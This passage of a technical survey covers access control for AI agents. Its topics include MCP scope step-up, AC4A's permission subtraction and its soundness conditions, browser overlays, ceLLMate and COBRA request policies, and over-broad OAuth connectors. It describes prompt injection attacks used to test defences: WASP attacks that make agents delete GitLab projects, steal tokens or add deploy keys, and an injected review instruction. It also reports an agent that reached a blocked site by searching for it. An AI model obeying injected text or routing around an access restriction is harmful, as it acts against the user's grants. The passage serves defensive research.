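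MCP lets servers work out the required scopes from a request's arguments. A calendar server could require one scope for June and another for July if it had defined those scopes. Its refusals would then give the client the same information as AC4A's permission function.

| Source | What the answer depends on | Form of the answer | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A's permission function | endpoint and arguments | one set of permissions, all needed | before the call runs |
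| Google's discovery documents | method | a list of scopes, any one of which is enough | in advance |
| Microsoft Graph's permissions file | endpoint and type of access | alternative permissions, with one recommended | in advance |
| GitHub's permissions header | endpoint | alternative sets of permissions | with the response |
| MCP's refusal | operation, and arguments if the server uses them | one set of scopes, all needed | after a failed attempt |

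The advantage of learning from refusals is that the information comes from the server that enforces the rule. But the agent has to attempt a call to learn what it requires, so the user can't find out at the start of a task which permissions the whole task will need. The list of supported scopes that an MCP server publishes doesn't solve this, because a refusal may include scopes that are not on the list.

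When a client first connects, it should request the scopes named in the server's initial response or, if the response names none, every scope on that list. In MCP, the list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions. If a server's developer puts every available scope on it and the initial response names none, a client that follows the rules will request them all.

After a later refusal, the client should request a new token with the scopes it asked for before plus those named in the refusal. It should then retry the call, but only a few times. Keeping the earlier scopes means that an agent asking for permission to add an event doesn't lose its permission to read the calendar. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a clarification in the July 2026 version, meant for long tasks that need more privileges partway through.

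The drawback is that the client's list of scopes only grows. If an agent needs to delete one event early in a long task, every later request for more scopes will include the scope for deleting events.

The procedure also works only if the client offers it. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report by a user of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent whose call failed because it lacked a scope. Cursor gave the user no way to add the scope during the session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. This was one user's experience with one version, but anyone who faces the same problem has a reason to grant broad access at the outset.

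MCP also requires servers to account for scope hierarchies, in which a broader scope implies narrower ones. For example, a server might require a read-only scope for checking availability when the agent's token holds the full calendar scope. If the server only looked for the read-only scope by name, it would refuse the call. The client would then have to ask the user for permission to read a calendar that the token already allows the agent to read and delete.

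## Checking whether granted permissions cover a call

An MCP server that checks for a scope only by name can reject a token that holds a broader scope. AC4A avoids this by subtracting the permissions the user has granted from those the call requires, and it allows the call if nothing is left.

### Subtracting permissions from the need

AC4A treats resource values as opaque text, so it can't determine by itself whether two time intervals overlap. Each application therefore supplies a function, `resource_difference`, that subtracts a resource specification the user has granted from one the call requires. It returns the unmet part as a finite set of specifications, which can have several members because subtraction can split a resource into pieces. For example, if a call requires all of 2026 and the user has granted only 12 June, an exact function returns the other eleven months and the other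 29 days of June.

Sharma and Grossman give an algorithm that uses this function. AC4A follows these steps for each action the call requires:

1. List the resources the call needs for this action.
2. Take one permission the user has granted for the same action, subtract it from every item on the list, and replace the list with the results.
3. Repeat with the next permission until the list is empty or the permissions run out.
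4. If anything is still on the list, refuse the call. Otherwise, go on to the next action.

AC4A allows the call if the list is empty at the end for every action.

Suppose an agent asks for all events from January and February 2026, and the user has granted permission to read each month separately.

| Step | Result of each subtraction | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | January and February |
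| Subtract January | January leaves nothing, February leaves February | February |
| Subtract February | February leaves nothing | nothing |

AC4A allows the call, although neither permission would have been enough alone. If the user had granted permission to write February's events rather than read them, AC4A would have skipped that permission in the second step and refused the call.

Java's file permission check also has to combine permissions. In an example from Java's reference page *Class FilePermissionCollection*, a program may read everything below `/tmp` and write the file `/tmp/scratch/foo`. Neither permission alone covers a request to both read and write that file, so the check must consider both, whatever order they were added in.

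The algorithm checks each call separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. If an agent has permission to write June's events, for example, AC4A treats its tenth deletion of a June event the same as its first. Zhou and Zhang group AC4A with systems that interpret a call through the application's own resources. A separate group contains systems that check the order of calls or how values pass between them.

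### What makes the subtraction safe

Sharma and Grossman call a `resource_difference` function sound if it doesn't allow access to unauthorized resources. They write that the algorithm remains sound as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need. In their example, an agent needs three tags and has permission for the first. The function can safely return exactly the other two tags or, more cautiously, all three.

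This condition is too weak. A function that always returned an empty set would meet it, because an empty set contains nothing outside the need. AC4A would then treat the call as fully covered after a single subtraction, so an agent with permission to create events on 1 June could create them on any date. AC4A would still refuse an action for which the agent had no permissions, but only because it would never run the function.

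To be safe, the function must return everything the call needs that the granted permission doesn't cover. The paper's condition is Remaining ⊆ Need, but safety requires Need \ Have ⊆ Remaining, where Have is the granted permission's resource. The table below applies both conditions to a call that needs June and July when the user has granted only June.

| Total remainder | Contains only what the call needs | Contains everything not granted | Decision |
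|---|---|---|---|
| July | yes | yes | refused, correctly |
| June and July | yes | yes | refused, correctly |
| nothing | yes | no | allowed, wrongly |
| July and August | no | yes | refused, correctly |

The second condition is enough because each subtraction has to keep any resource that the subtracted permission doesn't cover. If no permission covers 3 July, for example, that day is on the list at the start and is still there after the last subtraction, so AC4A refuses the call. The same is true of any other uncovered resource and any number of permissions.

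The paper's condition is still useful because it prevents a different problem. If a function added August to the remainder, AC4A could refuse a call for June and July even after the user had granted both months.

A function that over-approximates coverage can let an agent read data the user never granted. Suppose the user has granted 1 to 15 February 2026 and the function rounds this up to the whole month. A call for all of February then leaves no remainder, and the agent reads 13 days outside the grant. Sharma and Grossman write that if a function over-approximates coverage, for example by rounding up intervals, the order of the permissions may affect the result but the algorithm remains sound. Rounding coverage up does satisfy their condition, since it only makes the remainder smaller.

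If the claim is about rounding up the remainder, it is correct. A developer can safely round up what a call needs, as the monthly permission function does, or what remains after a subtraction. Granted permissions can only be safely rounded down.

### When the order of permissions changes the answer

A safe function can still give different answers depending on which permission AC4A subtracts first. Suppose a call needs the interval from 0 to 10, and the user has granted 0 to 5 and 5 to 10. The developer's function subtracts a permission only if it starts where the need starts, and otherwise returns the need unchanged.

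| Order of subtraction | Left after the first | Left after the second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5, then 5–10 | 5–10 | nothing | allowed |
| 5–10, then 0–5 | 0–10 | 5–10 | refused |

The function is safe because it never drops an uncovered part of the need. In the second order, though, AC4A refuses a call that the two permissions fully cover, and reports 5 to 10 as missing even though the user has already granted it. If the user tried to add that interval again, AC4A would flag it as redundant, because it uses the same function to detect redundant permissions.

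Sharma and Grossman require each application's function to be order independent, meaning the decision must be the same whatever order AC4A follows. Exact subtraction is always order independent, because removing two sets from a third leaves the same result in either order. To subtract intervals exactly, the function must be able to remove the middle of a need. For example, subtracting 4 to 6 from 0 to 10 should leave 0 to 4 and 6 to 10.

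A very cautious function, which returns the need unchanged unless one permission covers all of it, is also order independent because no subtraction can affect a later one. Order can matter for functions that, like the one in the table, handle some partial overlaps and ignore others.

AC4A leaves each application's developer to get this right, whereas Cedar, AWS's policy language, handles order once for every application that uses it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of Cedar written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The team proved that neither the order of the policies nor duplicates among them can change a decision, and that Cedar denies any request that no policy permits.

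They then generated millions of random inputs and compared the model's outputs with those of the production code. They found four bugs while working on the proofs and another 21 by testing the code. Cedar's problem is easier than AC4A's because Cedar never has to combine several permissions to cover one request. Each request names a single resource, and one matching permit policy is enough to allow it if no policy forbids it.

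A calendar's developer could still borrow the testing method. A test program could generate random needs and permissions, list the days in each, and check that every uncovered day stays in the remainder. This would catch the function that always returns an empty set. The program could then shuffle the permissions and check that the decision stays the same, which would catch the function that depends on order.

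### Ways to avoid handwritten subtraction

A developer can avoid partial overlaps by splitting the required permissions into pieces small enough that any single granted permission covers a piece either completely or not at all. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has functions for this. According to the documentation for its package *validation* (2025), one function splits a rule into rules that each have at most one action, one resource and one resource name. Another, `Covers`, compares two lists of rules and returns a yes or no, along with the rules that are not covered.

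A call for all of 2026 in a calendar could be split into 365 needs, one for each day, and twelve monthly permissions would cover them. Splitting doesn't work for `GameId(?)` in the tic-tac-toe program, because the wildcard includes games that nobody has played yet.

A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, can handle more cases. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas, which a solver can use to decide whether one policy permits every request that another permits. Random tests can only compare policies on a finite number of requests. If an application wrote both the required and the granted permissions as Cedar policies, the solver could check whether the granted permissions cover the required ones.

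The compiler supports only part of Cedar, and someone would still have to translate the application's resources into Cedar. The answer would also be less informative than AC4A's. Disselkoen and colleagues describe a search for a request that one set of policies allows and another doesn't. One such request is enough to show that coverage fails, but the user still wouldn't know everything that is missing.

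### Refusing calls the user has authorized

A conservative `resource_difference` function can make AC4A refuse a call that the granted permissions cover. In the tic-tac-toe program, the function returns an empty set if the permission is for the same game or for all games. Otherwise it returns what the call needs unchanged. Suppose there is only one past game and the user has granted permission to read it. The call that lists past games would return only that game, but AC4A refuses it because it requires `GameId(?)`.

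Sharma and Grossman accept this because the function would otherwise have to keep track of which games exist. The user can get the agent working again by granting permission to read all games, but that permission also covers every future game. A false refusal is therefore safe in itself but can lead the user to grant more access.

AC4A supplies helper functions that subtract intervals, trees and lists of fixed values, but they handle only simple cases, such as when one granted permission covers everything a call needs. With a helper like this, calendar permission for 2026 covers a call for June 2026, but twelve monthly permissions might not cover a call for the whole year. The developer has to write the code that checks whether the months add up to a year.

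A developer who offers two trees for the same data also has to write code that compares them. If a user grants access to a week as a single interval but the permission function describes calls by date, `resource_difference` has to convert the interval's timestamps into dates. Otherwise AC4A refuses every call for that week.

AC4A's notation can't always express the exact remainder. If a call needs every January and the user has granted all of 2026, the remainder is every January except January 2026. A specification can contain one value or a wildcard for all values, but it can't exclude a value. Listing the remaining years individually would take an infinite list if the calendar has no last year, so the function has to return every January. This doesn't cause a false refusal, since no finite list of single years could cover every January.

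### What the remainder is used for

When AC4A refuses a call, its dashboard shows the remainder so the user can see which permissions to add. If the agent asks for January and February and the user has granted only January, the dashboard shows February. As long as the function returns only permissions the call needs, the dashboard never suggests any others.

The algorithm in the paper stops at the first action that the permissions don't fully cover. If a call requires both read and write permission and the user has granted neither, the first refusal shows only one of them. After the user grants it, the agent retries and gets a second refusal for the other. Checking every action before refusing would let the algorithm report all the missing permissions at once.

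In an example from the cloud company Gcore, an account tried to give an existing Kubernetes role permission to delete roles, but didn't have that permission itself. Kubernetes refused the request with an error message that included the resource type (roles) and the missing action (delete).

Some evidence suggests that such details prevent people from granting too much. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) gave 32 system administrators six real problems in which software had denied access. More informative log messages cut the number of insecure fixes from 27 to 1 and improved diagnosis time by 64.2% on average. Shen and colleagues identify uninformative logs as one of the main reasons administrators grant excessive permissions. Their participants were professionals repairing conventional software, and the effect could be smaller for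 ordinary users, who may pay less attention to the message when they want an agent to finish a task.

The remainder could also help when a user withdraws a permission but an overlapping one keeps the access open. The documentation for the PostgreSQL database warns of the same problem. A database role has all the privileges granted to it directly, to any role it belongs to, and to everyone, so revoking a privilege from everyone doesn't necessarily remove it from every role.

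AC4A's redundancy check catches only some of these overlaps. It flags October as redundant if the user has already granted 2026, but if the user grants October first and then 2026, both permissions stay in force. A check when the user removes a permission would be more useful. AC4A could subtract the remaining permissions from the removed one and warn the user if the result is smaller than the original.

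For example, suppose a user removes an agent's permission for October but forgets a separate permission for 15 October. An exact function would return the other 30 days, showing that the agent still has access to the 15th. A cautious function might return the whole month, so the user would get no warning. A cautious function is therefore not good enough for confirming that access has ended, even though it is safe for deciding whether to allow a call.

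### The flight-booking demonstration

Sharma and Grossman's June and July calendar requests are part of a longer task in which the agent also books a flight for 29 June through Expedia and tries to get card details from a payment wallet. The prototype's agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and the researchers added permissions through the dashboard during the task. The following table shows the whole task for an agent that used APIs.

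| Agent's request | Permission required | Relevant permissions granted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check availability in June | read June 2026 | none | refused |
| Retry | read June 2026 | read June 2026 | allowed |
| Check availability in July | read July 2026 | read June 2026 | refused |
| Add an event on 29 June | create on 29 June 2026 | read June 2026 | refused |
| Search for flights | read flight data | read all flight data | allowed |
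| Book flight DL 1847 | create `Flight(DL 1847)` | read all flight data | refused |
| Retry | create `Flight(DL 1847)` | create `Flight(DL 1847)` | allowed |
| Retrieve credit card details | read the credit card | none | refused |

The flight booking shows that a user can let an agent search widely while limiting what it can buy. An agent with permission to book DL 1847 couldn't book a different flight number. But the permission doesn't include a date, and airlines often use the same number every day, so it would apparently also let the agent book DL 1847 for the wrong day.

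The last request shows that access to one application doesn't carry over to another. The agent had completed the booking through Expedia, but it still couldn't read the card in the wallet, and the API version ends with that refusal. The researchers repeated the task under the same permissions with an agent that used web pages.

All eight decisions are correct, but the cases are easy because either one permission covers the whole need or no permission covers any of it. AC4A never has to combine two permissions or subtract part of a need, which is where an unsafe or order-dependent function would cause problems. A call for June and July with a separate permission for each month would have been a harder test.

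Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A but don't report how often it wrongly allows or refuses calls, how many tasks agents complete with and without it, or how much delay the check adds. The delay may well be small, since Cedar's production code took a median of 10 microseconds to decide a request in the random tests, although Cedar does a simpler comparison. The error rates are harder to guess because they depend on code that each application's developer writes. The description of AC4A in Sharma and Grossman's code repository mentions more than 100 test scenarios, including tasks that span several applications and attempts to exceed the agent's permissions, but gives no results for them.

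## Controlling access to parts of a web page

AC4A checks an API call by its endpoint and arguments, but an agent that works through a browser supplies neither. It moves the mouse, clicks and types, and the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. A rule that let an agent click only at position (246, 1023) on the screen, an example from *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), would be useless because that position might hold a link on one website and a delete button on another. What is there also changes with the state of the page and the screen's resolution.

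Restricting which websites the agent may visit is also harder than it looks. In a preliminary experiment, Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

A permission therefore has to attach to something more stable than a click. It could be an element of the page, a request the page sends to its server, or a rule the website publishes for agents.

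### Covering elements of the page

A browser represents a page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM), which includes every heading, button and text field. Sharma and Grossman consider it impractical for AC4A to treat each element as an API endpoint, because a page often has thousands of elements. Instead, each page has a configuration file that maps selectors to resources and actions. Selectors are patterns from CSS, the web's styling language, and they match elements by features such as their ID or class. For example, `#calendarGrid` matches the element whose ID is `calendarGrid`, and the file could map it to `Year(2026)::Month(June)` and the read action.

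AC4A works out which permission each matched element requires and runs the same coverage check as for an API call. If the grant doesn't cover that permission, AC4A puts a dark box with a cross over the element before the agent sees the page. It repeats the check whenever the page or the grant changes. The user can still see the whole page in a separate view.

Many sites randomise their IDs and class names to deter data scraping, so AC4A also accepts selectors based on more stable features, such as a button's text. One element can also show different data at different times, as a calendar grid does when the user moves to another month, so the configuration can include expressions that read a value from the page at runtime. Sharma and Grossman's configuration for the work-week view of Outlook Calendar uses both techniques.

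| Part of the page | Selector | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar grid | `div.ZlutZ` | read | every day of the month shown on the month button |
| Save button | `span:contains('Save')` | write | the day in the "Start date" field |
| New event button | `span:contains('New event')` | create | `Year(?)`, meaning every year |

For the Save button, AC4A reads the start date, for example 06/29/2026, and splits it at the slashes into month, day and year. It then converts the month number to a name, so saving requires permission to write `Year(2026)::Month(June)::Day(29)`.

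AC4A enforces the same grants for API agents and browser agents, but under this configuration the same task requires different permissions in the browser than through the API. Adding an event on 29 June through the API requires permission to create events on that day. In the browser, the agent has to click "New event", which requires create permission for every year, and then "Save", which requires write permission for 29 June. If the user grants only the permission the API call needs, AC4A blocks the browser agent from clicking "New event". Granting the permissions the page needs also lets an API agent add events in any year and delete those on 29 June.

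The tic-tac-toe page has a milder mismatch. To keep the configuration simple, Sharma and Grossman made every Delete button require write permission for all games. An agent with permission to delete only game 45 can therefore do so through the API but not through the page.

In the example, Outlook's work week runs from Monday 29 June to Friday 3 July 2026, but the configuration assigns the whole grid to one month. If the month button shows June, an agent with permission to read only June can also see the first three days of July. Mapping each day separately would prevent this. Sharma and Grossman say that their mapping language doesn't yet support iteration over elements that a page generates dynamically, and they plan to make it more expressive.

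### The flight booking in a browser

In the browser half of the flight-booking demonstration, the agent opened Outlook without any permissions and reported that it couldn't view the schedule. After the user granted permission to read June, the calendar grid appeared and the agent found the free times. AC4A kept July covered. It also covered the controls for adding an event on 29 June, because the grant allowed only reading. The user did not grant permission to add the event, so the demonstration did not test the mismatch between the page and the API.

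On Expedia, AC4A covered the flight search area until the user granted permission to read flight data. It then revealed the flights and the search controls but still covered pop-ups advertising car rentals. After selecting a flight, the agent had to wait for permission to book it, and then for permission to read the card details at payment.

The overlays worked on two real websites whose developers had no part in the experiment. Otherwise, the evidence has the same limits as the evidence for API calls.

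### What an overlay leaves open

Elements that match no selector require no permission and stay visible. This is convenient because most headings, logos and menus contain nothing worth protecting, but it also gives the agent access to anything the configuration omits. For example, the Outlook configuration has no entry for deleting. If Outlook shows a delete button when the agent opens an event, an agent with permission only to read June's events could apparently delete them. A permission function can require broad permissions for unrecognised endpoints, but doing the same for unrecognised elements would hide most of the page.

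A redesign can open a similar gap. Sharma and Grossman warn that configuration files like the one they wrote for Outlook are fragile. The class name `ZlutZ`, for instance, looks machine-generated. If Microsoft changed it, the selector would match nothing, and AC4A would show the calendar to an agent that had no permissions. The selectors for "Save" and "New event" would also fail for someone who uses Outlook in French. Sharma and Grossman wrote their configuration without Microsoft's involvement, so third parties or a community of volunteers could do the same for other sites.

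A site's own developers can avoid this by adding the resource and action to each element as attributes, which stay with the element when its class name changes.

Whether an overlay hides anything also depends on how the agent observes the page. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says that browser agents typically use either screenshots or accessibility snapshots, which are text outlines built from the DOM. A box drawn over a calendar hides it in a screenshot, but the text underneath remains in the DOM. AC4A's browser agent writes Python code that operates the mouse and keyboard, so it might also be able to activate a covered button with a key press unless AC4A disables the button.

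*Prismata* (2026) describes a system that filters what the agent sees of a web page without changing the live page. The system removes forbidden elements from the captured page before the agent receives it. For read-only elements, it removes or disables the identifiers the agent would need to click on them. The agent can't bypass the filter to read the live page because it can act only through a fixed set of commands, none of which runs arbitrary JavaScript.

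SPIDES also changes what the agent observes, but it tracks where information may flow. Zverev and colleagues describe a shop page that contains a price, a customer review with an injected instruction, and a saved card number. The shop labels the review as untrusted and the card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The agent sees the price and placeholders for the other two. If the agent reveals the card number to itself, it needs the user's approval from then on to send data anywhere except the shop.

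In tests on 28 linked websites built for the purpose, SPIDES blocked all the attacks, and agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. However, its labels have the same weakness as AC4A's selectors, because on a site the user trusts, SPIDES treats an element's content as trusted and public if neither the element nor anything containing it has a label.

None of these filters can determine what a button does from its appearance, because the effect of a click depends on the page's scripts and the site's server. A harmless-looking button could send any request the site accepts.

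### Checking the requests a page sends

Meng and colleagues therefore apply the check to the HTTP requests that the browser sends to the site, for example when someone submits a comment or places an order. Each request has an address and a method, such as GET for fetching data or POST for submitting it. Unlike a click, a request usually has a fixed meaning on a given site. On GitLab, a service for hosting code, a POST request to `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a key that gives its holder access to the user's account, whichever button triggered it.

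ceLLMate is a Chrome extension that intercepts each request and checks it against a policy. To interpret the requests, it needs an agent sitemap, a file in which the site's developers or a trusted third party name each security-relevant request. Policies refer to these names. The following entries come from the ceLLMate paper's partial sitemap for Amazon.

| Request | Name | Policy |
|---|---|---|
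| GET the cart page | ViewCart | allow |
| POST a change to the cart | UpdateCart | allow |
| POST the final order | PlaceOrder | allow if the total is no more than a chosen amount |

The user can set the spending limit to any amount, without the extra nodes that AC4A would need. But the order request doesn't contain the total, so ceLLMate has to read it from the checkout page. It keeps the latest value in memory because the browser leaves that page before sending the order.

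This has the same problem with selectors, because the sitemap identifies the total as the fourth line of Amazon's order summary. If Amazon inserted another line above it, such as a discount, ceLLMate might compare the wrong number with the limit. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers mark the total with a permanent label instead.

ceLLMate could also check an old price if the agent adds items and places the order before the page updates the total. Amazon prevents this by disabling its checkout button until the new total appears. As a general stopgap, ceLLMate slows down rapid instructions from the agent.

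A limit on each order also doesn't limit total spending, since an agent could place two orders for $49 each. ceLLMate can count matching requests and allow only one.

For each task, a language model chooses policies from the site's list and fills in values such as the spending limit. It sees only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence the choice. The user then confirms the policies and values. If a request doesn't name a website, ceLLMate grants nothing.

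Meng and colleagues require a site's policies to form a partial order based on the actions they allow, so that the model can identify the least-privileged policy. A partial order doesn't guarantee a single least-privileged policy, because two policies might each be enough for the task while each allows an action the other doesn't.

### How well ceLLMate works

Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Two researchers had labelled each task with the smallest set of policies it needed. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly that set in more than 94% of the tasks in every category. In one mistake, a model chose a policy for adding items to a shopping cart when the user wanted to add a sofa to a wishlist.

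The models did less well when they also had to fill in values, getting everything right on 81% to 97% of the 32 shopping tasks that required this. For example, when asked to put a hair dryer in the cart and then change the quantity to three, they often left out the initial quantity. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to make them more specific, so accuracy on vaguer everyday requests could be lower.

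To test security, the team used WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on browser agents. When they replicated it, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models they tried. Attacks this weak could make a defence look better than it is, so the team assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the benchmark's attacks on GitLab, such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker as a collaborator.

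The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate chose the right policies for both tasks and blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that its enforcement works even when the model has failed completely. But every attack required an action that the policy forbade. Like AC4A, ceLLMate can't prevent misuse of permitted actions, such as posting a comment that an attacker dictated.

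ceLLMate adds a small delay, and agents usually spend much longer waiting for the language model. A series of 11 navigation steps on GitLab averaged 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate and 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries, an increase of 7.25%. With 300 entries, the increase was 15%. GitLab documents roughly 190 API operations, so a realistic sitemap would fall between these two sizes.

ceLLMate doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSockets, which many sites use to keep a connection open for real-time updates. These messages often have formats that only the site's own software can decode. A calendar that sent its changes this way would need another form of protection.

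### With and without a sitemap

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measures how much protection depends on having a sitemap. In the paper's system, COBRA, a language model writes a plan from the user's request before the system reads any web content. A modified version of ceLLMate's software then checks the agent's requests against the plan. COBRA can limit the agent to particular operations on a site if it has a sitemap that the user has approved. Otherwise, it can check only the host, the server named in the request's address.

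They tested both arrangements on 19 WASP attacks that involved an unauthorised request on GitLab or Reddit.

| Target of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded without a sitemap | Succeeded with a sitemap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a different domain | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| another operation on the same host | 14 | 14 | 0 |

In one example, the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and an injected instruction makes it add a deploy key, which gives access to a project's code. Both requests go to the same host, so a list of allowed hosts can't separate them. Although that follows from the design, it is useful to know that nearly three quarters of these attacks stayed on a site the agent was supposed to use. All legitimate tasks succeeded in both arrangements.

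A sitemap can't prevent two other attacks in the benchmark, because they used permitted requests and the harm came from the wording of the text.

COBRA handles gaps in a sitemap more strictly than ceLLMate, which leaves the user with whatever protection existed before. COBRA treats an approved sitemap as a complete list and rejects any operation that isn't on it. The agent may then fail at a legitimate task, but the user finds out that something is missing. A missing field within a listed operation is harder to notice. If the sitemap omits an order's price, for example, COBRA can't place a limit on it.

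COBRA requires users to approve the whole sitemap, and to approve it again if even a description changes. Until they respond, it checks only the host. Requiring approval protects against tampering, but few people are likely to read a long list of web requests carefully, especially the second time.

Zingrillo and colleagues say websites rarely publish agent sitemaps, so they built MESA, which explores a site and drafts one. Without human corrections, its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 26 Reddit tasks and 18 of 25 tasks on other websites. The drafts would give developers a useful start, but under COBRA's strict rule, more than a quarter of these tasks would fail unless somebody added the missing operations.

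### Rules for agents that choose to comply

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter arrangement, in which a website publishes a file, `agent-permissions.json`, listing what agents may do there. It resembles robots.txt, which site owners have used since 1994 to list the pages they would like search engines to avoid.

Each rule for page elements allows or forbids a type of interaction, such as reading, clicking or submitting a form, with elements that match a selector. Some rules also set conditions. In the paper's examples, one rule forbids clicking any element of the class `no-agent`, another allows an agent to click the "Post" button up to ten times an hour, and a third allows it to follow links if a person confirms.

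The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language for behaviour that no single element represents. For example, a site might require agents to add "_bot" to the username of any account they create, or forbid them to send direct messages to anyone except administrators. A site can also use the file to point agents to an API or MCP server, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than operating the page.

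The proposal deliberately leaves out enforcement, because many small sites couldn't run the necessary systems. An agent's own software can still apply the rules about elements reliably. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library that reads the file, and the program driving the browser can consult it before each click. The guidelines, however, work only if the model follows them. They also give a hostile site another place to put injected instructions, so the agent's software has to treat them as untrusted text.

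These rules express what the website's operator wants, which may have little to do with what the user wants. A calendar service could forbid all agents from deleting events, but one user's decision to share only June doesn't belong in a public file that is the same for everyone. The file also doesn't restrain a compromised agent whose software ignores it. Its main purpose is to let a site allow well-behaved agents and concentrate on blocking the rest.

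### Comparing the three

| | AC4A's page configuration | ceLLMate's agent sitemap | agent-permissions.json |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can hide | any element a selector matches | pages or data that the browser fetches separately | only what the agent's own software filters out |
| What it can block | clicks on covered elements | HTTP requests, with conditions on their details | only what the agent's own software refuses to do |
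| Who writes it | the site's developers or a third party | the site's developers or a trusted third party | the site's owner |
| What happens if an entry is missing | the element stays visible and usable | the request gets no added protection | the agent has no rule to follow |

AC4A's configuration and ceLLMate's sitemap would work better together than either does alone. If an agent may read only June but the server sends June and July in one response, ceLLMate would have to allow or block the whole response, whereas an overlay or a filter could hide July. A policy on requests could then stop deletions, even if the configuration had no entry for the delete button. Allowing deletions only in June would be harder if the request identified an event without its date. Permission functions have the same difficulty with APIs.

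All three need somebody to write and maintain a file for each site. Meng and colleagues compare the work of writing a sitemap to that of writing API documentation. They wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 operations. GitLab's software framework made this easier because it already lists which requests trigger which functions. They expected to propose the format to a standards body but hadn't yet done so when they wrote the paper.

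Some sites have no reason to take part. Marro and colleagues expect their file to appeal to shops, booking services and government portals, which benefit when an agent completes a task. Sites that rely on advertising lose money when software visits instead of people. Zingrillo and colleagues doubt that sitemaps will become common for the same reason, and because some owners may not want to expose their operations to agents.

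Support from the makers of agent software would matter just as much. If common browser-automation tools checked `agent-permissions.json` by default, developers would have to turn the check off to ignore the file. Marro and colleagues think large public services would be reluctant to do that, because websites could block them.

A browser maker can also set limits without requiring each site to describe itself. Google's design for agents in Chrome includes Agent Origin Sets, which control the sites an agent can use. According to Meng and colleagues, they distinguish only between read-only and read-write access. To comment on a GitLab issue, an agent would need write access to GitLab, which would apparently also let it add a deploy key if there were no other controls.

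## Choosing the narrowest OAuth scopes for a plan

AC4A and ceLLMate need somebody to describe a service's resources or requests. Where nobody has done this, the only limits are the service's own OAuth scopes. A developer can still reduce an agent's excess access by requesting the narrowest scopes that support its plan (the list of API calls the agent intends to make).

### How much access apps and connectors request

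ChatGPT and Claude reach services such as Gmail through connectors, which request a fixed set of permissions when the user first links an account. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the number of API methods those permissions allow with the number allowed by the narrowest scopes that would still support every action the connector offers.

| Connector | Methods under the requested scopes | Methods under the narrowest sufficient scopes |
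|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Google Drive | 27 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Gmail | 32 | 32 |
| Claude, Google Calendar | 15 | 15 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors only offered features for reading emails and events, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting them. The excess access in Claude's Drive connector came from an optional scope. The paper's table labels the Drive row "Google Storage", but the text describes the Drive connector.

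These counts date from late 2025, and either company may have changed its connectors since. They also understate the excess for any single task, because even the narrowest scopes for a connector have to support everything it can do.

Conventional apps have the same problem. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied third-party apps that organisations add to Microsoft 365. They found more than 8,000, but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069, each of which requested between 1 and 32 permissions. They grouped these apps by purpose and ran three algorithms to find those with unusual permissions for their group. All three flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%.

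Some of the requests are hard to explain. Vacation Tracker, which manages employees' leave, requests permission to change calendar events for every user in the organisation. The project management service monday.com requests permission to change every user's authentication methods, including phone numbers and authenticator settings.

The flagged 13% may include apps that stand out because they request too little access, or because they use rare permissions that cover only one team, so the figure doesn't estimate how many apps have too much access. Longo and colleagues examined eight of the flagged apps by hand and report that the unusual permissions looked excessive or hard to justify in six. Their descriptions of the individual apps support this for only four.

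The comparison also misses excess permissions that similar apps share. The descriptions of HubSpot and Applauz present them as notification tools, but both request permission to read Teams conversations. So many other notification apps do the same that the algorithms rated these two among the least unusual.

Watching what apps do gives more direct evidence. *OAuthHub* (2026) reports an analysis of 62 apps from Google's Marketplace. Researchers signed in with test accounts, used each app's main features and recorded the data it fetched. Canvas, a learning platform, had full access to Google Drive but only read files, so that students could attach them to assignments. Slack's Drive add-on could see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, but it needed only to create files or change how they were shared. A feature that the researchers didn't try might have needed more access, so this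 method can overstate how much of an app's access is unnecessary.

Choosing scopes more carefully would remove only part of an app's excess access. According to *OAuthHub*, Google's scopes are often so coarse that an app has to fetch more data than it needs and filter it afterwards.

### Ordering scopes by the methods they allow

Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope is another enforcement point. The agent submits its plan, and a solver works out the narrowest scopes for it. MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have, then checks each call against the approved scopes. The agent can't bypass this check because MiniScope holds the user's credentials and doesn't share them with the agent.

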